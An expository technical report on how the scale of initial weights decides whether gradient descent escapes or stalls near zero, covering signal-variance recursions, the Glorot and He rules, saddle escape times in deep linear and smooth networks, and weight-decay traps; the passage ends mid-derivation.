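# How the scale of the initial weights decides whether gradient descent succeeds or gets stuck in neural networks

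## Initial weights, their scale, and what it means for training to get stuck

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. If the initial weights are typically too small, the error can stay at its starting value for a long time, or permanently. If they are too large, the arithmetic can overflow at the first step. Two rules, from 2010 and 2015, are now the standard ways to choose a size that avoids these problems. The wider question of where training ends up from a given start requires some more terms.

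### A network, its loss and gradient descent

The plainest architecture is the fully connected network. An input x, say the pixel values of an image, passes through L weight matrices one after another:

f(x; θ) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} φ(… φ(W₁x)))

Here θ stands for all the weights, and L is the depth. Each matrix multiplies its input vector, and the activation function φ then acts on each entry of the result separately. A common choice is ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Older networks used the sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, or tanh, which maps it to between −1 and 1. The entries of the intermediate vectors are the hidden neurons, and the width m is the number of neurons in a hidden layer. Practical networks also add a constant, the bias, to each neuron's sum. It usually starts at zero, and the derivations below leave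 it out. If φ(z) = z, the network is called a deep linear network. It can compute only linear functions, but its error is still a complicated function of the weights, which makes it a useful test case for theorists.

The loss, or risk, is the error that training minimises. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and targets yᵢ, the squared loss is

R(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ‖²

Classifiers more often use cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A network that outputs zero for every input gives every class the same probability, so with ten classes its cross-entropy is log 10 ≈ 2.30. The loss of a badly initialized classifier typically stays at this value.

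Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small steps against the gradient ∇R, the vector of the loss's derivatives with respect to each weight:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇R(θₖ)

The learning rate η sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a gradient estimated from a small random batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent. Theorists often let η shrink towards zero instead, so that the steps merge into a continuous path, the gradient flow dθ/dt = −∇R(θ). Along this path the chain rule gives dR/dt = −‖∇R(θ)‖², so the loss never rises and movement stops only where the gradient is zero. Finite steps can increase the loss, which is sometimes an advantage, because a large step can jump out of a place that gradient flow would never leave.

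### Why the weights start random

If every weight in a ReLU or tanh network with at least two weight layers starts at zero, gradient descent never changes any of them. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (Golikov, 2020) shows that the gradient for a weight matrix on a single example is the product of two vectors: the forward signal (the activations entering the layer) and the backward signal (the output error carried back through all the layers above). When all weights are zero, the hidden activations are zero, so the top matrix gets no gradient. The error also cannot pass back through the top matrix, so the lower matrices get no gradient either.

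Equal non-zero weights fail for a different reason. If all hidden neurons in a layer start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they compute the same activation, receive the same error signal and make the same update, so they stay identical throughout training. A layer of 256 such neurons can represent only what a single neuron could. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) called this the problem of symmetry breaking in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the report that made gradient training of multilayer networks popular. In a numerical check with 16 hidden neurons in *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, the largest difference between any two neurons' gradients was 0.00 with constant weights and 0.16 with random weights of the same typical size.

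Rumelhart and colleagues' remedy was to start from "small random weights". The starting weights can be written as θ(0) = αu, where u is a random draw from a fixed distribution with mean zero and the initial scale α sets how small the weights are. Their variance is proportional to α². In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all weights by α multiplies the output by α^L, because each of the L layers contributes one factor, so the scale has a larger effect in deeper networks. With L = 6, the output at α = 0.1 is a millionth of what it is at α = 1.

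### Stationary points, saddles and basins

A stationary point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. It is spurious if it is not a global minimum, meaning some other setting has lower loss. A spurious minimum is a spurious stationary point with no point of lower loss in its immediate neighbourhood. A saddle is a stationary point from which some direction leads downhill.

A saddle is harder to leave when the second derivatives of the loss don't reveal its downhill direction. Consider a linear network with one weight per layer. With two weights and a target slope s > 0, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − s)², which near zero is approximately ½s² − s·w₁w₂. At w₁ = w₂ = 0 the gradient vanishes, but the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) has eigenvalues +s and −s. The negative eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which both weights grow together. A saddle whose Hessian has a negative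 eigenvalue is called strict. With three weights, the loss near zero is approximately ½s² − s·w₁w₂w₃, and all second derivatives at zero vanish too. The loss still falls when all three weights grow together, but this decrease appears only at third order. Moving each weight from 0 to 0.01 lowers the loss by about 10⁻⁴·s with two weights and 10⁻⁶·s with three. The three-weight saddle is called degenerate, or non-strict.

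Beyond the toy model, *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the all-zero point is also a degenerate saddle in any linear network with three or more layers, unless the zero function locally minimises the loss. A survey, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), shows that in a chain like the one above, the saddle is strict when exactly two weights are zero, and the chain's second derivatives all vanish when more than two are zero. The trouble therefore comes from many layers being near zero at once, which a small α produces. Linear networks with one hidden layer have only strict saddles. In deeper ones, according to *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (2021), the degenerate saddles occur at a limited set of loss values, each the lowest that a linear fit of some restricted rank can achieve.

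This matters for a popular argument that saddles are harmless, because the argument puts no bound on how long gradient descent takes to converge, as Golikov points out. In the optimistic form that Golikov summarises, all local minima are global in linear networks and in wide enough non-linear ones, and gradient descent from a random start then converges to a global minimum almost surely. Generic results of this type also rely on the saddles being strict, which is why the lecture notes describe the degenerate saddle at zero as a hurdle for them. How long gradient descent takes to escape that saddle depends on how far away it starts, which α controls.

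A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends at a given point, and a failing basin is one that leads to a spurious point. In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, Kolen and Pollack mapped some basins for a network with two hidden neurons on exclusive-or (XOR), the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They held seven of the nine parameters fixed, varied the other two between −10 and 10, and trained from each of 40,000 grid points for up to 200 passes through the data. Similar maps for the simpler function OR, at increasing magnification, showed boundaries that looked fractal, so two arbitrarily close starting points could lead to quite different networks. Kolen and Pollack used learning rates of around 3 and identified the non-zero learning rate as one cause of these intricate boundaries, so the maps describe gradient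 descent with large steps and may not apply to gradient flow.

### Three kinds of flat loss curve

When the loss stops falling, the weights can be behaving in any of three very different ways, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

A network that seems stuck may be on a plateau, where the loss stays high for a long time but falls if training continues. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, recorded a plateau in a sigmoid network with five weight layers. The activations of the top hidden layer fell almost at once to their lower limit of 0, where the sigmoid is nearly flat and passes back almost no gradient. Around the hundredth epoch (for a fixed dataset, an epoch is one pass through the data), the activations began to recover on their own and learning resumed. A network with one more layer did not recover during training.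 They proposed that the first layers' random features are useless at the start, so the gradient pushes the top layer's activations towards zero, which for a sigmoid is the flat end of the curve. A run of finite length cannot show whether the deeper network was on a longer plateau or permanently trapped.

The weights may also collapse to zero for good. Something must pull them there, and the usual candidate is weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights with coefficient γ. When the weights have a small scale α, the data's pull on each weight in a network of L layers is of order α^(L−1), while the penalty's pull is of order γα. With three or more layers, the penalty's pull is stronger once α is small enough, and zero turns from a saddle into a local minimum. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) notes that weight decay keeps the total gradient from vanishing even when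 the data contribute nothing to it, so a gradient of normal size may not mean that the network is learning from the data. The paper suggests checking whether weight decay alone accounts for the gradient.

In the remaining case, training stops making progress at weights that are clearly not zero, with a poor fit. Rumelhart and colleagues found this on XOR. Two of their hundreds of runs ended at the same bad solution, in which the network answered two of the four input patterns correctly and gave 0.5 for the other two. After 6,587 presentations of each pattern, more training enlarged the weights without changing the errors. They report in a footnote that the network escaped this minimum at a learning rate of 0.5 or above, while the stuck run used 0.25. Whether a point is a trap therefore depends on the step size as well as the loss surface. Below, "trap" means a failing basin for plain gradient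 descent with small steps.

The size of the weights distinguishes these cases better than the loss does. On a plateau near zero, the weights are tiny and slowly growing, and in a collapse they shrink towards zero. At a poor non-zero solution, the weights are of ordinary size, and the loss has often fallen part of the way before it stops.

### How the signal changes from layer to layer

"Small" needs a yardstick, and the standard one comes from following the size of a signal through the layers of a network that has not yet trained. Take hidden layers of width m, with independent weights of mean zero and variance c/m. A neuron in layer l + 1 receives the sum

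hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

over the m activations xⱼ of layer l. The weights are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms drop out of the expected square, which leaves

E[hᵢ²] = m · (c/m) · E[xⱼ²] = c · E[xⱼ²]

The activations are themselves ReLU outputs, xⱼ = max(0, hⱼ), of the sums in the layer below. Those sums are symmetric around zero, so ReLU removes half of the mean square: E[xⱼ²] = ½E[hⱼ²]. Writing q_l for the mean square of the sums in layer l, the two facts combine into

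q_{l+1} = (c/2) · q_l

Each layer multiplies the mean squared signal by c/2, so k layers multiply it by (c/2)^k. At c = 2 the signal keeps its size at any depth, but in a deep network even a modest error in c changes it enormously. At c = 1 it halves at every layer, and about 10⁻⁹ of it remains after 30 layers. At c = 3 it grows by half at every layer and is nearly 200,000 times larger after 30.

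The backward signal follows the same rule, because ReLU's slope is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the same weights carry the error back. The derivation treats the backward signal as independent of the weights it passes through, which Golikov notes is not strictly true. The gradient for a weight is the product of a forward and a backward signal. When signals shrink with depth, a layer near the input has a strong forward signal and a weak backward one, and a layer near the output has the reverse. Glorot and Bengio, who first worked this out for linear activations, found that the two effects cancel, so in a network of constant width the weight gradients start at about the same size in every layer. Shrinking signals therefore leave every layer with small gradients.

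The recursion describes an average over random draws. The width does not affect this average, but it does affect how closely a particular network follows it. In *How to Start Training*, Hanin and Rolnick (2018) proved that variance 2/m is the only choice that preserves the mean squared length in a ReLU network, and that the fluctuations in that length from layer to layer grow exponentially with the sum of 1/m over the hidden layers. For constant width the sum is roughly L/m, so "wide" here means wide compared with the depth.

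Dive into Deep Learning gives an example with ReLU layers of width 256 and weights with standard deviation 0.01, once a common choice. Here c is 0.0256 and the factor per layer is 0.0128, so nine layers multiply the mean squared gradient by about 10⁻¹⁷. A simulation gave 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. A classifier with eleven weight layers and these initial weights, trained for ten epochs on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing in ten classes), stayed at a loss of 2.30 and 10% accuracy, which is no better than random guessing. With the same standard deviation, a network with a single hidden layer was slow only in the first epoch and then reached 87% accuracy.

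### The Glorot and He rules

The field found its answer to the vanishing signal in two steps. Before 2010 a common recipe drew each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. This gives variance 1/(3n), so that even without ReLU the mean squared signal falls to a third at every layer. Glorot and Bengio asked for two things: the forward signal should keep its variance, which requires n_in · Var[w] = 1, and so should the backward signal, which requires n_out · Var[w] = 1, where n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer. The requirements conflict unless the two numbers are equal, so they took a compromise:

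Var[w] = 2/(n_in + n_out)

When every layer has width m, this variance is 1/m, so c = 1. Their tests used tanh, which is nearly linear for small inputs. With six weight layers, the new rule cut the test error on a synthetic shape-recognition task from 27.15% to 15.60%. On handwritten digits it made little difference, reducing the error from 1.76% to 1.64%.

With ReLU, c = 1 loses half the signal at each layer. He and colleagues put the missing factor back and arrived at

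Var[w] = 2/n_in

which is c = 2. The comparison between the rules came out less one-sided than the formula suggests. A ReLU network with 22 weight layers trained under either, though under He's rule its error began to fall sooner. At 14 layers the final error rates on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, were practically equal, 33.82% for He's rule and 33.90% for Glorot's. Only at 30 layers did the Glorot start stall completely, with vanishing gradients, while the He start converged. A loss of 2⁻²² in the mean squared signal was a nuisance, then, and one of 2⁻³⁰ stopped learning altogether.

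He and colleagues also used the recursion to explain why the team behind VGG, a well-known family of image networks, could not train its deeper models from scratch. The team had used a standard deviation of 0.01 for the initial weights in every layer. In one of the deeper models, which had ten convolutional layers, the gradient that reached the second layer was about 17,000 times smaller than it would have been under He's rule.

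Both rules are still in everyday use. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, recommends He's for ReLU and its relatives and Glorot's for tanh and sigmoid. But *Dive into Deep Learning* lists a variance of 1/(3n_in), a sixth of He's, among the common defaults of standard frameworks. A ReLU network initialized with this variance loses five sixths of its mean squared signal at every layer.

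Training also fails when the initial variance is too large, in ways that depend on the activation function. ReLU has no upper limit, so signals explode. In the textbook's example, weights of standard deviation 1 at width 256 multiply the mean squared signal by 128 per layer, and after a single training step the next pass overflows. Sigmoid and tanh are bounded, and large weights push their neurons into the flat ends, where the slope is close to zero and almost no gradient gets through. Kolen and Pollack tested the effect of scale on the XOR task. They drew the initial weights uniformly between −ρ and ρ, tried values of ρ from 0.1 to 10, and counted the networks that had not learned the task after 50,000 epochs. Failures were rare for ρ up to 0.5, but the failure rate climbed from 5% to 50% between ρ = 2 and ρ = 4. They argued that saturation alone cannot explain this rise, since it should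 matter only at much larger weights.

### What the rules leave open

The variance calculation describes the network before its first update. Once training begins, the weights depend on the data and on each other, and Glorot and Bengio noted that simple variance calculations no longer apply. The initial scale does not ensure that the factor per layer stays near 1, so very deep networks also use normalisation layers, which rescale the activations at every step, and residual connections, which give the signal a path around each layer.

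Some of the conditions these rules enforce may be unnecessary. Golikov observes that under cross-entropy, a vanishing output at the start does not break the optimisation. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, make the backward condition redundant. Part of the damage from a small α therefore comes from the step size, and a different optimiser can fix it.

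A network that starts training successfully can still end with a high error. The 30-layer network that only He's rule could train reached a top-1 error of 38.56% on ImageNet, clearly worse than the 14-layer network's 33.82%, and He and colleagues could only guess why. Hanin and Rolnick's theory and experiments deal with problems that keep a network from ever beating chance. They explicitly separate these from problems that arise later in training, such as saddles and spurious minima.

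In shallow networks, the recursion for signal sizes is least useful for predicting whether training gets stuck. With one hidden layer, a signal has little depth over which to shrink, so the recursion gives no reason to avoid a very small α, even though such a start lies right beside the saddle at zero. The initialization rules also fix the variance at a constant divided by the width, but other powers of the width are possible, and the choice of power decides whether a very wide network learns new features or behaves like a linear model around its starting point. The recursion doesn't depend on the targets y, so the same α gives the same signal sizes whether the labels are easy to fit, hard to fit or pure noise. But the direction in which the weights leave zero, if they leave it at all, depends on how the inputs correlate with the targets.

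## Exact models without weight decay: how long training stays near zero weights

For a few simplified networks, we can calculate how long the weights stay near zero. The simplest has one weight per layer, and a short integral gives its escape time. Wider linear networks and smooth non-linear ones leave zero in almost the same way, so this small model is a good guide to whether a plateau will be short or outlast any realistic training run. None of these models includes weight decay, which can make the weights collapse permanently instead of eventually escaping.

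### One weight per layer

Take a linear network with L layers and one weight in each, so that its output is w₁w₂⋯w_L·x. Let the inputs have mean zero and variance one, and let the best linear fit to the targets have slope Γ > 0. This slope is the signal strength. In general Γ = ‖E[yx]‖, the size of the correlation between inputs and targets. Apart from a constant, the loss is ½(w₁w₂⋯w_L − Γ)². Weights that all start at α > 0 receive identical gradients and stay equal, so gradient flow becomes a single equation for their common value w:

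dw/dt = w^(L−1) · (Γ − w^L)

The bracket is the remaining error. The factor in front of it is the product of the other L − 1 weights, which the error signal has to pass through to reach any one weight. While w is small, w^L is negligible beside Γ, and the equation simplifies to dw/dt ≈ Γw^(L−1). Dividing by w^(L−1) and integrating from α up to a threshold ϑ gives the escape time:

L = 2: t = log(ϑ/α) / Γ

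L ≥ 3: t = (α^−(L−2) − ϑ^−(L−2)) / ((L−2)Γ)

With Γ = 1 and ϑ = 0.5, the times are:

| Depth L | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 98 |
| 4 | 48 | 4,998 |

Including the neglected term w^L would add less than 0.15 to each entry. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η covers η units of time, so with α = 0.01 and η = 0.01, the two-layer chain needs about 390 steps and the four-layer chain about 500,000.

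The difference comes from the kind of saddle at zero, which is strict for two weights and degenerate for three or more. Dividing the simplified equation by w gives the relative growth rate, Γw^(L−2). For L = 2 this is the constant Γ, the size of the negative eigenvalue of the Hessian at zero. The weights grow exponentially, so every doubling takes log 2/Γ, and starting ten times smaller adds only 2.3/Γ to the wait. For L ≥ 3 the relative growth rate shrinks to zero as w does, so the first doubling is the slowest. In the four-layer chain that starts at 0.01, the doubling to 0.02 takes 3,750 of the 4,998 time units.

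The resulting loss curve is flat for a long time and then drops steeply. When the four-layer chain reaches w = 0.5, its loss has only fallen from 0.50 to 0.44. Over the next 1.8 units of time, w rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.06.

At equal α, deep chains start with a much smaller output than shallow ones, but this accounts for only part of the gap. Two layers at α = 0.01 and four layers at α = 0.1 both start with an output of 10⁻⁴ times the input, yet training stays near zero weights for 3.9 units of time with two layers and 48 with four.

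### From single weights to matrices

Real layers are matrices whose entries start at different random values. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied linear networks of any fixed width with Gaussian starting weights multiplied by α, in the limit α → 0. They defined the escape time as the time the norm of all the weights takes to reach a small fixed radius. The escape time grows like log(1/α) for two layers and like α^−(L−2) for L > 2 layers, as in the chain.

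The agreement arises because, as α shrinks, the path by which gradient flow leaves zero approaches that of a network of width one, embedded in the wide network and rotated. Every weight matrix on this limiting path has rank one, and the path points along the strongest direction of the correlation between inputs and targets. Jacot and colleagues' proof requires one direction to be strictly the strongest, which holds for generic data.

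The network learns only one direction when its weights first leave the region near zero, so a target with several directions can produce several plateaus in the loss. Jacot and colleagues conjectured that gradient flow from very small weights moves from saddle to saddle, and that the rank of the function the network computes rises by one each time. They trained a network with four weight layers and width 100 to recover a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three, and the loss had three plateaus.

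They also tested how the plateau depends on width. Networks with L = 4 and widths 10, 100 and 1,000 learned a 5 × 5 matrix from 100 examples, with ten random starts at each width. The initial variance was a power of the width m. When the variance shrank more slowly than 1/m, the plateaus disappeared as the width grew. When it was 1/m in every layer, they lasted about as long at width 1,000 as at width 100. When it shrank faster than 1/m, wider networks had longer plateaus.

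The chain explains this pattern. An m × m Gaussian matrix with entries of variance m^−β stretches a typical vector by a factor of about m^((1−β)/2), which corresponds to α in the chain. For β > 1 this factor falls as the width grows, so a wider network starts closer to the saddle. The initial weights can therefore be too small because the variance shrinks too fast with width, even if nobody chose a small α. The choice of β also affects very wide nonlinear networks.

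Small starting weights make training slower but can lead to a solution that generalizes better. Jacot and colleagues trained linear networks on 20% of the entries of a 30 × 30 rank-one matrix and measured the error on the rest. Networks with large starting weights learned matrices of almost full rank and predicted the hidden entries no better than a guess of all zeros. With small starting weights, gradient descent found a low-rank solution, so the test error approached zero.

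ReLU networks keep part of this structure. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that in the fastest direction out of the saddle at zero, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. This is weaker than rank one, since the bound reaches only 2 at the sixteenth layer, but it means that deeper layers are biased towards rank one.

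### When the product starts with the wrong sign

The chain above starts with a positive product and a positive target slope, so every weight only has to grow. If the target slope is −1 instead, the positive weights shrink, and one of them has to pass through zero before the product can become negative. Two equal weights shrink together and converge to the saddle at zero, so neither crosses it. Shamir (2018) gives this example in a footnote to *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*.

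Weights that start with different sizes cannot all reach zero together. Under gradient flow, every squared weight changes at the same rate, 2P(s − P), where P is the product of the weights and s is the target slope. The difference between any two squares therefore stays constant. The smallest weight crosses zero first, the product changes sign, and all the weights can then grow in size.

The crossing can still take a very long time. Shamir proved that if L weights start close to 1 and the target slope is −1, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in L. The weights first fall to about 3/4, which makes their product at most (3/4)^L, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷ for L = 50. Each weight's gradient contains the product of the others, so progress almost stops until one weight becomes negative.

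A second theorem shows that the number of steps is also exponential in the depth when the weights are drawn independently with mean zero and variance one, which is Glorot's rule at width one. The probability of this approaches one exponentially fast as depth grows, and even an exponentially large learning rate does not remove the delay. Glorot's rule preserves the mean square of the product of the weights, but rare large draws dominate that mean square, so the product is usually much smaller. For example, a standard Gaussian weight has an average absolute value of about 0.8, so the product of 50 such weights has an average size of about 10⁻⁵, although its mean square is exactly 1. This is an extreme case of the fluctuations that Hanin and Rolnick found to grow with the ratio of depth to width.

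Shamir's upper bound on the number of steps nearly matches the lower bound. Under mild conditions on the initial weights, gradient descent converges after exponentially many steps, so in this report's terms the chain is on a plateau rather than in a trap.

Width removes much of the problem, because a matrix can usually change into another matrix without passing through zero, as a single number must to change sign. Shamir tested this with 25 × 25 matrices, the target −I (minus the identity), depths from 2 to 8 and 50 runs per setting, each capped at a billion steps. Training time still grew exponentially with depth when the weights started from Glorot's rule or from identity matrices with very small noise, but not when they started from identity matrices with larger noise. In further experiments with other objectives, Shamir found that exponential delays were not particularly common.

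### Smooth non-linear networks

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) gives the most precise results on the first escape for non-linear networks. It studies networks with one output, a squared loss and a smooth activation φ with φ(0) = 0 and a positive slope at zero. Tanh meets these conditions, as do GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, but ReLU itself does not. The first r weight layers start at scale α and the remaining L − r layers at scale one, so r is the number of layers that suppress the signal.

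The proof has to show that the small layers grow together, as the equal weights of the chain do. In a linear network, the difference in squared norm between neighbouring layers, ‖W_{ℓ+1}‖² − ‖W_ℓ‖², stays constant under gradient flow, because multiplying either layer by 1 + s changes the output in the same way, so both squared norms change at the same rate. A curved activation breaks this equality, because φ((1 + s)z) differs from (1 + s)φ(z). Rawal and DeWeese derived an exact formula for the drift, which depends on zφ′(z) − φ(z). For tanh, this quantity is about −⅔z³ near zero, so its magnitude is below 10⁻⁶ at z = 0.01, a typical value near the saddle. The imbalance between layers therefore stays almost constant until the weights move away from zero.

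What remains is a feedback loop between the first layer and the output. Let g be the factor by which the first layer amplifies the signal, and let p be the overlap of the network's output with the linear part of the target. The overlap drives the first layer: g² grows at a rate proportional to p. The first layer in turn drives the overlap, which grows at least in proportion to g^(2r−2). Together these make p proportional to g^r, and substituting this into the growth of g² gives

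dg/dt ∝ Γ · g^(r−1)

This is the simplified chain equation again, with r in place of L. The escape time follows, up to a constant factor:

r = 1: 1/Γ

r = 2: log(1/α) / Γ

r ≥ 3: α^−(r−2) / Γ

The total depth affects only the constant in the wait. A network with twenty weight layers, two of which start small, therefore has a mild logarithmic wait, like a two-layer network. But multiplying all the starting weights by a small α makes r = L, so the wait grows with depth exactly as in the chain.

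Rawal and DeWeese checked the law in simulations with r from 1 to 6. For each r they fitted the unknown constant at the smallest α and used it to predict the escape times at the other, held-out values of α. The predictions agreed closely with the measured times over 12 random starts. For r = 4, with tanh, GELU and SiLU, the fitted constant drifted by about 3% as α rose from 0.12 to 0.40 times the threshold, and by about 10% at 0.60. The drift is in the expected direction, since the law describes the limit of small α. One calibration point per r was also enough when the inputs were images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10), and the predictions still held when ordinary or stochastic gradient descent replaced gradient flow.

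The dependence on Γ also held when Rawal and DeWeese built targets from several non-linear features and varied the angles between them, so that their linear parts could reinforce or cancel one another. Predictions based on Γ missed the held-out escape times by 0.8% on average, compared with 38% to 49% for formulas that ignored the angles. Training can therefore stay near zero weights for a long time even when each feature is strong, if the features' linear parts nearly cancel.

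The theory assumes Γ > 0. If the target has no linear correlation with the inputs, nothing drives the loop at leading order, and any escape happens on a different, unknown timescale. XOR is an example. With inputs coded as −1 and 1 and the target x₁x₂, the average of yx over the four patterns is zero. For a real dataset, Γ is the norm of (1/n)Σyᵢxᵢ, which can be computed before training. If the labels are pure noise, this norm shrinks roughly like 1/√n, which suggests a longer wait on larger datasets. The theorem covers such cases less well, because its constants also depend on how much of the target the linear part leaves unexplained.

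Training can also leave zero without succeeding. The first escape follows a single linear direction, however many features the target has, and growth along it can reduce the loss only as much as a linear fit would. If a linear fit explains a tenth of the target's mean square, this growth lowers the loss by at most a tenth. Rawal and DeWeese leave open whether further plateaus follow.

### What depth gives back after the escape

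Multiplying layers together slows deep networks near zero weights but can speed them up later. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, showed that if each of the L layers has size σ, the output changes at a speed proportional to σ^(2(L−1)). Compared with σ = 1, the output of a four-layer network changes a million times more slowly at σ = 0.1 and 64 times faster at σ = 2.

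Whether the layers grow enough to speed up learning depends on the task. Watanabe and colleagues studied linear regression in which the variance of the inputs and the target's coefficients both follow power laws across directions, and they summarised the task's difficulty with an exponent p. When p < 1, the target depends heavily on directions in which the inputs barely vary, and the weights must keep growing to fit it. Once the weights have moved away from zero, the loss of a network with L layers falls with training time t as t^(−pL/(1+p(L−1))). For p = 0.4, the loss falls as t^−0.40 with one layer, t^−0.57 with two and t^−0.73 with four. When p > 1, the weights stop growing and the loss falls as t^−p at every depth.

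This law measures time from the escape, and the escape time in their analysis grows as before, like log(1/α) for two layers and α^−(L−2) for deeper networks. In a rough calculation, the deeper network escapes later but overtakes the shallower one if training runs long enough. The calculation sets all the unknown constants to one and uses p = 0.4, α = 0.01 and the escape times of the chain. Two layers then reach a loss of 0.01 after about 3,200 units of time, while four layers need about 5,600, of which 5,000 are spent on the plateau. To reach a loss of 0.001, the two-layer network needs about 178,000 units and the four-layer network only 18,000.

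This gain does not require small initial weights. For hard tasks, Watanabe and colleagues proved the same exponents at the standard initial scale, where the network does not start near the saddle. Deeper networks need inputs of very high dimension before the predicted rate shows clearly. In experiments on a regression task built from images, the loss fell more steeply in deeper networks, as expected. ReLU networks showed the same pattern more weakly, with lower final losses for deeper networks on a hard task and no consistent difference on an easy one.

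### Does gradient descent always escape?

*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) gives a precise version of the argument that saddles are harmless. It proves that gradient descent from a random start, with a small enough constant step, almost surely converges to a local minimum or goes to minus infinity. The theorem requires the loss to be twice differentiable, which it is not for ReLU networks, and every saddle to be strict.

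The second condition holds for linear networks with two layers. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) uses this to show that gradient descent reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. With three or more layers, the same argument cannot rule out that training ends at a degenerate saddle. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) conjectures that gradient flow reaches a full-rank solution from almost every starting point.

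Jacot and colleagues' theorem has a similar gap. They proved that training escapes from zero with probability one for up to three layers, but only with probability at least one half for deeper networks. The bound is one half because flipping the sign of the first weight matrix flips the sign of the output, so about half of all small initializations have a slightly lower loss than the zero network. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so it cannot bring these networks back to zero. Jacot and colleagues expect the other half to escape too.

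Larger initial weights can avoid the difficulty. According to *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, gradient descent from Glorot initialization encounters no degenerate saddle if the linear network is wide enough.

In the equal-weight chain, the weights grow from every positive α, but if α is too small, a finite training run ends before they leave the plateau. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps at η = 0.01, or 100 units of time, and Γ = 1. A two-layer chain reaches w = 0.5 in that time from any α above 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Three layers need an α of at least about 0.01, four layers 0.07, and six layers 0.22. With a weaker signal, Γ = 0.1, the four-layer chain needs an α of at least 0.2.

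A larger learning rate η helps, but stability at the minimum limits how large it can be. Large steps are harmless near zero because the loss is flat there. At the minimum with Γ = 1, the curvature of the four-layer chain is 4, so gradient descent becomes unstable once η exceeds 2/4. Even at that limit, the chain that starts at 0.01 needs about 10,000 steps to escape. Optimisers that adapt the step size to the gradient can take larger steps near zero and smaller ones later.

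In classification, a network may predict correctly even if training ends on the plateau. The predicted class depends only on which output is largest, so tiny outputs in the right order give the right answer even though the loss has barely fallen. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) proves that in sufficiently wide networks with a vanishing initial scale, gradient flow can classify all the training examples correctly while the weights are still near zero. The weights later escape along a single rank-one direction, which restricts what the network can predict, so accuracy need not rise steadily as the loss falls.

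## Exact models with weight decay: when near-zero weights become a trap

Weight decay can keep a network's weights near zero permanently, even if they would grow without it. In networks with three or more layers, once the weights are small enough, weight decay shrinks them faster than the gradient from the data can grow them. The threshold can be calculated exactly for a chain with one weight per layer.

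### The chain with a penalty

Adding (γ/2)Σwᵢ² to the loss ½(Γ − w₁w₂⋯w_L)² gives, for equal weights, the gradient flow

dw/dt = w^(L−1)(Γ − w^L) − γw

With two layers this is w(Γ − γ − w²), and the size of a positive starting weight doesn't affect where w ends up. If Γ > γ, w converges to √(Γ − γ) from every positive start. If Γ ≤ γ, w shrinks to zero from every start, and zero is then the global minimum.

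With three layers, weight decay can make zero a spurious minimum. For Γ = 1 and γ = 0.1, the equation is dw/dt = w² − w⁵ − 0.1w, which is zero at w = 0, 0.100 and 0.964. Weights that start below 0.100, such as 0.09, fall to zero, where the loss is 0.5. Weights that start above 0.100, such as 0.11, grow to 0.964, where the loss is 0.145, almost all of it from the penalty.

For small γ, the edge of the basin is close to (γ/Γ)^(1/(L−2)), where the gradients of the penalty and the data term cancel. The table gives exact values for Γ = 1.

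| Depth L | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no threshold | no threshold |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 0.567 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.756 | 0.387 |

The second value of γ is a common setting for image networks. At that strength the trap is negligible in a three-layer chain, but a ten-layer chain falls into it whenever all its weights start at the same value below 0.387.

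When the product of the weights starts with the wrong sign, weight decay can also turn a plateau that gradient descent would eventually escape into a trap. In Shamir's chain of 50 weights near 1 with a target slope of −1, the data loss pulls on each weight with a force below 10⁻⁶ during the long wait for one of them to cross zero. A penalty of γ = 10⁻⁵ pulls ten times harder, so all the weights decay to zero before any of them can cross.

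A strong enough penalty removes the non-zero minimum altogether. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, derived the limits for linear networks of any depth. With inputs of variance one, a non-zero minimum exists only if

γ < Γ^(2−2/L) · L(L−2)^(1−2/L) / (2L−2)^(2−2/L)

and its loss is lower than the loss at zero only if

γ < Γ^(2−2/L) · (L−2)^(1−2/L) / (L−1)^(2−2/L)

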